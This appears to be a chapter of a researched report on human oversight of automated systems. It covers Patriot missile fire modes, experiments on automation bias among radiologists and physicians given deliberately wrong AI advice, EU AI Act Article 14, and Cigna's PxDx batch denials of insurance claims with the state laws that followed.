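The Army responded by changing the chain of command to add oversight of firing decisions, teaching crews how to question the software's classifications, and testing a new coordination centre meant to give decision-makers a fuller picture. But during a test of upgraded software in 2006, crews again shot at simulated friendly aircraft. In 2017 Hawley wrote that such errors still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the test script.

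### The case for veto when seconds matter

Requiring a crew's consent before firing can also lead to deaths if the target is real. A ballistic missile can arrive before the crew has finished checking it, and a large salvo can overwhelm people who have to approve each shot. Despite his criticism, Hawley supports highly automatic operation against such attacks.

Suppose operators decide in time on 60 percent of tracks. In those cases, they approve firing at 95 percent of real missiles and wrongly approve firing at 20 percent of friendly aircraft. Under veto, the system also fires at the 40 percent of tracks on which nobody decided in time.

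| Target | Share fired at under consent | Share fired at under veto |
|---|---|---|
| Real missile | 0.6 × 95% = 57% | 57% + 40% = 97% |
| Friendly aircraft | 0.6 × 20% = 12% | 12% + 40% = 52% |

The two arrangements differ only in what happens to the undecided tracks. With more time or better information, that 40 percent shrinks and the results become nearly the same. With no time to decide, the system never fires under consent and always fires under veto. The calculation assumes that operators judge equally well in both modes, which probably makes veto look better than it is, since people tend to leave defaults alone.

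Whether consent or veto would lead to fewer deaths depends on how many of the undecided tracks are missiles and how many are friendly aircraft. If a missile that gets through would kill 50 people and a mistaken shot would kill two, veto saves lives when there is more than one missile for every 25 friendly aircraft. A mass attack would involve far more missiles than that. These figures are invented, but a military planner could estimate the real ones by showing crews the same recorded tracks in both modes and counting mistaken shots, missed missiles and late decisions.

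In Iraq in 2003, Patriot engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles during 30 days in which coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. The Defense Science Board judged that the automatic protocol was suited to heavy missile attacks and poorly suited to these conditions. It also counted about 60 Patriot fire units, which meant millions of chances for a unit to observe a friendly aircraft. Patriot missiles hit two friendly aircraft, only about one for every 20,500 sorties. Yet those two made up 18 percent of the 11 engagements by American units, because real targets were so rare.

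The Defense Science Board called for more operator control. An Army briefing had gone further and recommended operating Patriot manually instead of on automatic, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). After White's death, the Air Force imposed a very strict form of consent: Patriot could fire only with its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast to wait for authorisation, and Hawley thinks the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war. No more Iraqi missiles came, so the effect of the delay was never tested.

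### Choosing the mode by type of target

A compromise that uses veto for ballistic missiles, which leave little time, and consent for aircraft, which usually leave more, makes sense only if the system can tell them apart. In 2003 it could not do so reliably. The software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and reported a ballistic missile when there was none. As Hawley describes it, the battery that killed White was in an automatic mode specifically for ballistic missiles, so the compromise was already in place, and a false classification bypassed the consent step meant for aircraft.

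The choice of mode therefore needs information independent of the software's classification. Commanders know when they expect a large attack and where their own aircraft will be. The Defense Science Board recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft. Patriot could require consent for anything in such a corridor, whatever symbol the software gives it, and allow veto mode elsewhere during a mass attack. The system could return to requiring consent after a set time unless a commander renewed permission for veto mode.

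This would also fail if a real missile crossed a corridor or a damaged aircraft left one. Somebody would also have to keep the corridors up to date, since the Tornado inquiry found that planners had not accounted for the positions of Patriot batteries when they wrote the procedures for returning aircraft.

### What US policy requires

The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), a directive on autonomous weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires rigorous testing, training and established procedures, but it does not require a person to approve every shot.

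The directive covers both arrangements. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* roughly matches consent to the Pentagon's "semi-autonomous" category and veto to its "operator-supervised" autonomous weapons. The phrase "appropriate levels" leaves the people who apply it a lot of room for interpretation. Hawley saw an earlier requirement for "positive human control" have little effect on air defence because officials considered it met if a person was at the console.

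The 2023 wording may already have been replaced, or may be soon. In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) noted that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 had ordered an update, and warned against reducing testing or operators' ability to exercise judgement. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports a 90-day deadline, which ended in early September.

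Congress may also write some of the rules into law. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, a Senate bill would require human supervision, a way to intervene or stop the weapon, and fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control. Operators would have to receive adequate monitoring data, and the system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. A veto could satisfy the requirement for a way to intervene, so the Pentagon would still decide how many seconds an operator needs to use it.

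## Wrong AI suggestions given to radiologists and other reviewers

Lack of time explains only part of the Patriot crews' mistakes, because people also accept wrong advice from machines when they have several minutes to check it. Researchers measure this by giving professionals cases with known answers and a deliberately wrong suggestion, then counting how many accept it. The share who reject the suggestion is the catch rate, which a bank or hospital cannot get from its approval log.

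### Flight simulators and the second crew member

Psychologists began measuring automation bias in flight simulators in the 1990s. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes commission errors, in which a reviewer adopts a machine's wrong output, from omission errors, in which the reviewer misses a problem the machine did not flag.

In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment in which students flew a simple flight simulation and watched accurate gauges. Some also had an automated aid that announced events. When the aid failed to announce one, these students responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students who had only the gauges. When the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, about 65 percent of responses followed the aid.

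The same researchers tested two remedies. Two-person crews made both kinds of error as often as people working alone, so a second person watching the same aid added as little as Citibank's extra reviewers did. Accountability gave mixed results. Students made fewer errors if they expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, but not if they expected to justify something else, such as their speed. In a study of professional pilots, telling them they would be held accountable made no measurable difference, though pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more. An employer who logs reviewers' names but questions them only about their backlog is probably encouraging speed over accuracy.

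### Twelve wrong suggestions in mammography

The best-known medical experiment is *Automation Bias in Mammography* by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, published in 2023. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps determine the patient's follow-up. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, presented as coming from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the remaining 40 were wrong.

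The group sizes in the table come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America.

| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

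Experience hardly mattered when the AI's suggestions were correct. When they were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones but still got more than half the cases wrong. The inexperienced group gave the AI's accuracy a median rating of nine out of ten and their own skill two out of ten, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias, and Mammography Assessment*. Reviewers who rate their own skill so far below the AI's accuracy have little reason to overrule it.

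The AI did not exist; the researchers chose the suggestions themselves, and no patient's care depended on the answers. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, also points out that 12 wrong suggestions in 40 is far more than systems in clinical use make. It is unclear which way this biases the result. Frequent errors give readers more chances to become suspicious, so a system that is wrong once in a hundred cases might be more likely to mislead them on that case.

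The 60-point drop also overstates the harm, because it compares scores after wrong suggestions with scores after correct ones, rather than with unaided scores. If inexperienced radiologists would have got 60 percent right alone, the correct suggestions raised their score by 20 points and the wrong ones lowered it by 40. The experiment shows convincingly that wrong advice can sway radiologists at every level of experience, but its percentages should not be used as forecasts for a hospital.

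### Smaller effects with real software

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which nine radiologists read 20 scans twice, at least four weeks apart, once with and once without commercial software that marks possible aneurysms (bulges in the brain's arteries that can burst). The software gave at least one false alarm on half of the scans.

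The three least experienced readers rated the arteries that the software falsely marked as certainly clear in 19 of 30 readings without the software, but in only 7 with it. They also recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans with the software, compared with 9 without it. The three most experienced readers gave 19 clear ratings out of 30 both with and without the software. All three groups worked faster with it, and the average reading time fell from 179 to 136 seconds. The least experienced readers also found every real aneurysm with the software, compared with 69 percent without it, so removing it would have led them to miss more aneurysms.

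Groups of three are too small to show that experts are immune. But a mark on an artery is easier to check than a BI-RADS category, because the reader can look at the spot for a bulge. Two radiologists also said they would feel compelled to follow up on an AI finding they doubted, for fear of legal trouble. More careful reading would not solve that problem because, like the importer's finance manager facing an angry director, they were not free in practice to refuse.

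Rosbach and colleagues studied 28 pathology experts who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI. Wrong advice overturned previously correct estimates at a rate of about 7 percent, within the 6 to 11 percent range found in earlier medical studies. This rate includes only reversals of correct estimates, so it is not directly comparable with the mammography figures. Time pressure did not make reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

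Reviewers can also be more suspicious of a machine than of a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) gave four radiologists mammograms that either an AI or another radiologist had already marked. The odds that they would overturn a wrong first opinion were about twice as high when it came from the AI. Across both kinds of first reader, they corrected 193 of 394 false alarms and 20 of 52 missed cancers. They also added 55 false alarms and dismissed 13 cancers that the first reader had found.

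Those figures give a catch rate of 48 percent (213 of 446 errors), with about one new error for every three corrected. The catch rate was lower for missed cancers, at 38 percent, than for false alarms. A missed cancer has no mark on the screen to show the second reader where to look. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study that isolated this omission error. Ten British screening readers working alone found a median of 71 percent of the cancers that an AI had missed, but only 39 percent when they used that AI.

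### Language models advising doctors

A language model can produce a fluent argument for a wrong diagnosis. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan worked through six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate, serious errors. That group scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for the group that received unaltered advice. Only half the cases contained errors, so the drop on those cases was probably about twice the average drop.

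Fluency may not be the main cause. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether it came from an AI or a human expert. A trial in routine care, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, found no detectable difference between the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's report and the notes of doctors who did not. This is some evidence against wholesale copying, but it does not show what the doctors did when the chatbot was wrong.

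In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, saw an AI's answer with its sources, and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

When the AI was right and the physician wrong, the physician switched to the AI's answer 64 percent of the time (110 of 171 cases). When the AI was wrong and the physician right, the physician gave up the right answer 35 percent of the time (17 of 48). If r is the share of these disagreements in which the AI is right, the advice helps as long as

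0.64 × r > 0.35 × (1 − r),

which is true whenever r is above about 0.35. In the experiment r was 0.78, so the advice helped a great deal even though the physicians failed to resist it in a third of the cases where they should have. A hospital could therefore see its average accuracy rise while its doctors performed poorly as a check on the machine. If a few of the AI's errors are far more dangerous than the rest, the average is the wrong number to watch.

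### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A simple remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgement before seeing the system's suggestion. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. One group saw the AI's assessment together with the image, while the other had to enter a provisional diagnosis first.

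The radiologists who judged first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely revised their diagnosis after seeing its answer. They took no more time overall but found the AI less useful. When they disagreed with it, they were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Judging first made the AI influence them less, partly because they became attached to their own answers.

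Having reviewers judge a case before they see the AI's answer is a poor choice if the AI is usually better than they are. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared the two orders with 70 American doctors and a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors scored 85 percent when the AI went first and 82 percent when they went first, a difference that was not statistically significant. With conventional resources alone, they scored 75 percent. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that matter most for treatment, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher. Judging first took about a minute longer per case on average, or 92 seconds longer (723 against 631) after the researchers excluded six doctors who had not followed the instructions.

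The doctors' diagnoses also influenced the AI's. In a sample of cases, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48 percent of the time when the AI had seen them, compared with 3 percent when it had produced its list first. An organisation that wants two independent opinions has to keep the doctor and the AI from seeing each other's until both are complete.

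Wrong advice can still mislead people who judge a case before seeing it. The physicians in Chanda's study who gave up a correct answer had all committed to it first. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025), radiographers and students judged X-rays before seeing the output of an AI that was right on only 12 of 21 examinations. The AI's feedback still did not help them when it was wrong.

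MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial of 105,934 women, shows that the arrangement is at least practical on a large scale. According to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026), radiologists in the AI group read each mammogram first without the AI's marks and then with them. Sánchez reports that this group found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two radiologists, and had 44 percent less reading work. MASAI did not compare this order with showing the marks first, so it cannot show how much the first unmarked look contributed.

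That first look may also keep reviewers in practice. Bainbridge thought automation would deprive people of that practice. At four Polish centres, doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4 percent afterwards. The study had no control group, as Sánchez notes, so a change in the mix of patients might also explain the fall.

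### Forcing people to think

Recording a judgement first is one of several cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt a quick reaction so that a person thinks the problem through. Unlike the forcing functions in cars and payment software, these are meant to change how a person reasons, which is harder to control.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (*To Trust or to Think*, 2021) tested three ways of showing an AI's suggestion to online participants who chose ingredient substitutions to make meals healthier. One showed the suggestion only on request, another showed it after the participant had made a choice, and the third made the participant wait for it. Participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions with these designs than when they were simply shown the suggestion and an explanation, but they still accepted some.

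Participants tended to dislike the designs that worked best. These designs mainly helped people who already enjoyed thinking hard about problems, so the least reflective reviewers, who most need help, may benefit least. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) adds that too much disruption can overload people and make their work worse. A researcher quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* expects doctors and lawyers to tolerate more friction than consumers do. That is plausible for a few serious decisions a day, but the hospital doctors rushed through a compulsory pain assessment, which suggests that professionals also lose patience.

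### Explanations

Regulators and software companies often propose adding explanations to AI output so that people can spot its mistakes. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases and varied the form of GPT-4's advice. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI, and 7.2 points higher than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

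The researchers conclude that explanations help physicians identify errors, but their figures for cases in which both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong make this doubtful.

| Form of the advice | Share who followed the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 30.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 30.4% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification | 80.0% |

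The step-by-step reasoning did not make radiologists better at rejecting a wrong diagnosis. GPT-4 was right slightly more often in that format (80 percent of cases, compared with 75), which may account for some of the gain. Step-by-step reasoning kept its advantage after a statistical adjustment for the model's correctness, but lost it when the researchers looked only at cases where the model was right in every format or wrong in every format. Radiologists given wrong advice did worst when it came as a list of five diagnoses, although such a list resembles the way doctors are taught to keep alternatives in mind.

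Source citations can be just as persuasive. When the physicians in Chanda's study were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases where they judged that no citation supported the AI, but in only 8 of 23 where they judged that one did. Some physicians may have rated a citation as supportive because the AI had already convinced them, so the citations may not have caused all of that difference.

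*Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* suggests that the results are mixed because people choose whether an explanation is worth the effort of checking. If so, an explanation helps when it makes a mistake quick to see. For the importer's finance manager, the note "the account number changed on Tuesday", shown beside the old and new numbers, would be more useful than three paragraphs on why the payment looks safe.

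### Warnings about bias

General warnings have worked poorly. In the study of two-person crews, training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. All 44 physicians in the ChatGPT trial had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so whether the training helped is unknown, but it clearly did not prevent the problem. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes research in which clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong AI advice even after being told that the system was unreliable.

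A warning about a particular case gives the reviewer more to act on than a general warning. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians received ChatGPT's advice on six cases, with errors planted in the advice for three. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light signal for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

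The extra models take computing time but little of the physician's time. The models may all make the same mistake and show a green light beside a wrong answer, which could leave the physician less alert than having no light. The trial reported the average effect of the whole package, so it does not show how often this happened.

Labelling the source of the first opinion takes even less effort. Sossavi and colleagues randomly told second readers whether the first opinion came from an AI or a person, and the share of cases in which they corrected an error rose from 13.6 to 19.1 percent.

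### Planted test cases

None of these remedies measures whether an organisation's own reviewers are catching errors. Airports measure this with threat image projection, software that inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. If the screener flags it, the software displays a message that it was a test. If the screener misses it, the software reports and records the miss.

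Planted cases also make errors less rare for reviewers of a good AI system, who otherwise see few and are likely to become worse at noticing them. In a laboratory version of baggage screening published in 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one in a hundred did. A few planted cases per day may not be enough to restore attention, however.

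Suppose a reviewer handles 200 items a day and the organisation adds four deliberately wrong ones. This increases the workload by only 2 percent, but getting a useful estimate of the reviewer's catch rate takes time. If the reviewer catches 14 of the first 20, the catch rate is 70 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 48 to 85 percent. After 200 planted cases, which would take ten weeks, the same rate would have an interval of about 63 to 76 percent. A manager should therefore pool results across a team before drawing conclusions about one person.

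Planted errors have to resemble real mistakes. Screeners can learn to recognise stock pictures of guns, and a payment clerk who always sees the same fake supplier will learn to spot that supplier instead of signs of fraud. The tests should also include omissions, such as a mammogram from which the AI's correct mark has been removed. The software must withdraw every planted item before it can affect a patient or move money, even if the reviewer approves it. Staff may resent being tricked, but they are more likely to accept the tests if managers announce the programme in advance and use the results to fix the review screen or the workload before blaming anyone.

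### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or lending, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the Act's term for the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the system's output.

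Awareness is a modest goal, because general warnings have achieved little. The article sets no minimum catch rate and does not explicitly require anyone to measure one. A company could try to comply with a training slide about automation bias and an "override" button, and a regulator would have to rely on the word "effectively" to argue that this was not enough.

A more specific rule covers remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The checks must be separate because two officers who look at a suggested match together may both accept a wrong one. Even separate checks would be safer if the officers compared the suspect with several similar faces without knowing which one the system had chosen. The law does not require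 this comparison, and it lets EU or national law waive the two-person rule in policing, migration, border control and asylum if the rule would be disproportionate.

An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, including hiring, lending and biometrics, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

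### Whether oversight rules make matters worse

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, argued that these policies can do harm. He examined 41 of them and found that they require people to do a task they mostly cannot perform, according to the evidence. The policies then make flawed systems look acceptable. An agency can buy a questionable algorithm because a person will check it, and when the algorithm causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame that person.

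Green would shift the burden of proof to agencies. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan.

Others accept much of the evidence but think oversight can be repaired. Johann Laux proposed in 2023 that institutions should plan for overseers to fail, much as democracies divide power because they do not fully trust officials. In 2024 Sarah Sterz and colleagues argued that an effective overseer must meet four conditions: the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, self-control, and the right intentions. These proposals answer the claim that oversight can never work, but they are weaker against Green's point about legitimacy, since an agency can announce that it meets all four conditions without testing any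 of them.

The experiments support Green's case for testing more than they support general pessimism. Sossavi's second readers caught nearly half of the errors, and false alarms did not sway Kim's most experienced readers. But results varied so much with the task and the reviewer's experience that no agency can assume its own staff will do as well.

A study published in 2025 by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination by AI. About 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with recommendations from an AI. Some were given a fair AI, and others were given one that discriminated by gender. Participants followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination.

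A single biased recommendation can look reasonable. A recruiter who sees one rejected woman cannot know that the system would have accepted a man with the same record, because the pattern appears only across many cases. An auditor can find it by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in gender, and careful review of individual files cannot replace this test. The fair AI led to less biased choices, although the professionals' own prejudices still affected them. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the researchers concluded that overseers need guidance on when to override a recommendation.

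## Doctors who sign off automated insurance denials and prescriptions

Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. At Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, doctors signed hundreds of thousands of denials without opening the patients' files, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023, based on internal records and interviews with former employees.

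### How PxDx worked

Cigna called the system PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". The company listed certain tests and treatments and the illnesses for which it would pay for each. When a bill arrived, software compared the procedure with the patient's diagnosis. If the pair was not on the list, the software marked the claim for denial and sent it to a medical director, a doctor whom Cigna employs to review claims. Former employees said that medical directors signed the denials in batches without seeing patient records, and one said that it "takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

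Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director, Cheryl Dopke, denied 121,000 claims in January and February. In two months, a second director denied more than 80,000 and a third denied more than 63,000.

One of Dopke's denials went to Nick van Terheyden, a physician whose own doctor suspected that a vitamin D deficiency was causing his bone pain. A $350 blood test confirmed it, but Cigna refused to pay because the test was not "medically necessary". When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, which only a test could have revealed. An independent reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the blood test.

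Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created PxDx to pay for routine screenings faster, and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It also said PxDx never stopped anyone from getting care, because the review came after the treatment. That is true of the treatment under review, but a patient who gets an unexpected $350 bill may skip the next test. Faster payment is consistent with the reporting, since the software can speed up both approvals and denials.

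The dispute over whether doctors examined the claims is harder to resolve, and Cigna declined to give details. The evidence against the company is also incomplete, because nobody outside it knows how many claims the system approved. The counts come from a spreadsheet column headed "PxDx", which former Cigna doctors said recorded denials.

### What a five-minute review would take

Cigna's doctors denied 300,000 claims in two months. At 1.2 seconds each, this took 100 hours, while reading each claim for five minutes would have taken 25,000 hours. Two months contain about 40 working days, so the doctors would have had to read 7,500 claims a day, which is 625 hours of work, or enough to occupy 78 doctors full time. Dopke alone denied about 3,000 claims per working day, which took her about an hour at 1.2 seconds each. Reading them for five minutes each would have taken her 250 hours.

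Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built PxDx, told ProPublica that reviewing every denial by hand would mean hiring many more doctors and would not be efficient. He said that before PxDx it was often cheaper to pay a small bill than to have a nurse and a doctor review it. Former executives estimated that processing an ordinary denial cost a few hundred dollars.

A short review might still have been affordable. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It estimated that it would deny 17,800 claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. At an assumed rate of $150 an hour, a five-minute review by a doctor would cost $12.50. Reviewing all 17,800 claims would take about 1,500 hours a year, less than one full-time job. Obtaining the medical records would cost extra, perhaps more than the review itself.

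### How a required review became a signature

The software had already made the decision before the doctor saw it. She could agree with 50 denials in ten seconds, a fifth of a second each. To disagree with one, she would have had to pick it out of the batch, get the file and read it. If that took five minutes, disagreeing took 1,500 times as long as agreeing.

She also had little reason to pick out any particular claim. Two former Cigna doctors said the claims lacked even basic information such as the patient's race and gender. More time would have achieved little without the records, because a procedure code does not show why another doctor ordered the test.

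Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how quickly they had cleared PxDx cases. ProPublica does not report a formal quota, but a published count can work like one. A doctor who opened every file would look unproductive, and the scorecard would not count the wrong denials she stopped. A Patriot crew had to hurry because a missile might have been on its way, but the doctors had no such reason to rush a claim for a blood test done the month before.

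A better screen would leave the decision blank, show the relevant part of the record, and take one decision per claim. The scorecard could list how many of each doctor's denials an outside reviewer later reversed, next to the number of cases cleared. Cigna could also have adopted a fail-safe default and paid any claim that no doctor had read by a deadline. It had paid for every nerve test without review before it put the test on the list. Under this default, Cigna would have to choose which denials were worth a doctor's time. It would also pay for some unnecessary tests, and customers would pay for those in their premiums. Muney defended the list as a way to refuse care that Cigna considered unneeded or even harmful.

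A stronger defence of bulk denials is that if a policy excludes a test for a given illness, a doctor who reads the file cannot change the answer. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public insurance programmes, automatically stop payments on wrongly coded claims, but they do not automatically deny claims on medical grounds. Van Terheyden's letter, however, gave a medical reason. An insurer that wants to skip the doctor could label such refusals as exclusions, and patients could then see the rule before they had the test.

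### What few appeals do to error detection

Cigna estimated in one document that only 5 percent of people would appeal a PxDx denial. Most of the bills came to a few hundred dollars, and former employees said the company knew that many patients would pay rather than fight.

Suppose that one denial in ten is wrong. Among 300,000 denials, 30,000 patients get a bill that Cigna should have paid. If 5 percent of them appeal and all of those win, the appeals reveal 1,500 errors and leave 28,500 undetected. A manager who divided the successful appeals by the denials would calculate an error rate of 0.5 percent instead of 10 percent. Because wrong denials save the insurer money, it has less reason to look for them than for wrong approvals, which cost it money.

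A high success rate on appeal does not show the overall error rate either. According to ProPublica, a congressional committee told Cigna in a letter that members of the company's Medicare Advantage plans (private plans for people on Medicare) appealed about one in five refusals to authorise treatment in advance and won about 80 percent of those appeals. So about 16 percent of all refusals were found wrong on appeal, about 4 percent were upheld, and the other 80 percent were never appealed. The overall error rate could be anywhere from 16 to 96 percent, though it is probably well below 80 percent because people with strong cases have more reason to appeal. These refusals came before treatment, so the figures do not apply to PxDx.

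An insurer could better estimate how often its denials are wrong by having outside doctors read a random sample of them. Reading 300 denials for five minutes each would take 25 hours. If 30 were wrong, the error rate would be about 10 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 7 to 14 percent. The sample would include patients who paid without complaining.

### The lawsuits

Cigna customers sued in California in July 2023, arguing that PxDx broke a state rule requiring insurers to give each claim a "thorough, fair, and objective" review, according to The Hospitalist. In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd let part of the suit proceed but found that the six named plaintiffs had not adequately supported their claims for denied benefits, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). He also accepted Cigna's argument that three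 plaintiffs could not claim that PxDx had denied their treatment, as InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports. Patients can struggle to prove that a particular denial came from PxDx, because the letter carries a doctor's signature whether or not PxDx was used.

By August 2026, two plaintiffs remained and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides asked the court to give the plaintiffs until 29 October 2026 to file their argument for a class action and to set a May 2027 deadline for motions. The existing schedule put the trial in November 2027. A second class action over PxDx was under way in Connecticut and shared witnesses with this one. Neither case had reached trial by August 2026, so no court had decided after a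 trial whether the doctors' signatures amounted to a review.

### What the law asks of the clinician

California's SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, took effect in January 2025. It bars insurers from letting software deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may make that decision. The reviewer must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The law covers reviews after treatment as well as before.

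SB 1120 therefore requires more than a signature. A doctor who signs 50 denials in ten seconds, without any records, has not considered a patient's history. The law is specific about information but much weaker on time and independence. California sets maximum times for insurers' decisions but no minimum. SB 1120 bars software from replacing the professional's decision, yet an insurer may still show the doctor a recommended denial before she forms a view. The law also does not limit how many cases a doctor may decide in a day. An insurer could automatically open each record beside the "deny" button and log every click as a review.

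Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, goes further by requiring a medical director to review each medical-necessity denial individually, exercise independent medical judgement, and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. This should rule out batch signing, though a doctor who agrees with the software 3,000 times a day could still describe every decision as independent. Texas's SB 815 (2025) bars automated systems from making such a denial even in part. A strict reading would forbid pre-filled denials, but regulators will have to decide when advice becomes a partial decision.

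Since January 2024, federal rules have required Medicare Advantage plans to consider each patient's history, doctors' recommendations and clinical notes. A physician or another professional with suitable expertise must review a denial before the plan issues it. Medicare's WISeR programme, planned for six states from January 2026, also requires a clinician to decide on any recommendation not to pay. But the contractors that employ those clinicians earn a share of the spending they prevent, which gives them a financial reason to prefer denials.

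These rules set no minimum reading time and, like Article 14 of the EU AI Act, no minimum catch rate. A regulator could enforce them better by collecting data on the time spent on each decision, the number of decisions per doctor and the results of random audits.

State insurance laws also generally do not apply to employers that pay their workers' medical bills themselves and hire an insurer only to run the plan. Federal rules require those plans to consult a suitable health professional when a patient appeals a medical judgement. Cigna expected 95 percent of patients not to appeal, and this requirement would not help them.

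### Utah's staged review of AI prescriptions

Utah is testing a system that starts with full human review and reduces it in stages. On 5 October 2026 the start-up Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI prescribes creams and other topical treatments for mild to moderate acne. Adults answer a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone. The AI can select only from pre-approved treatments, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

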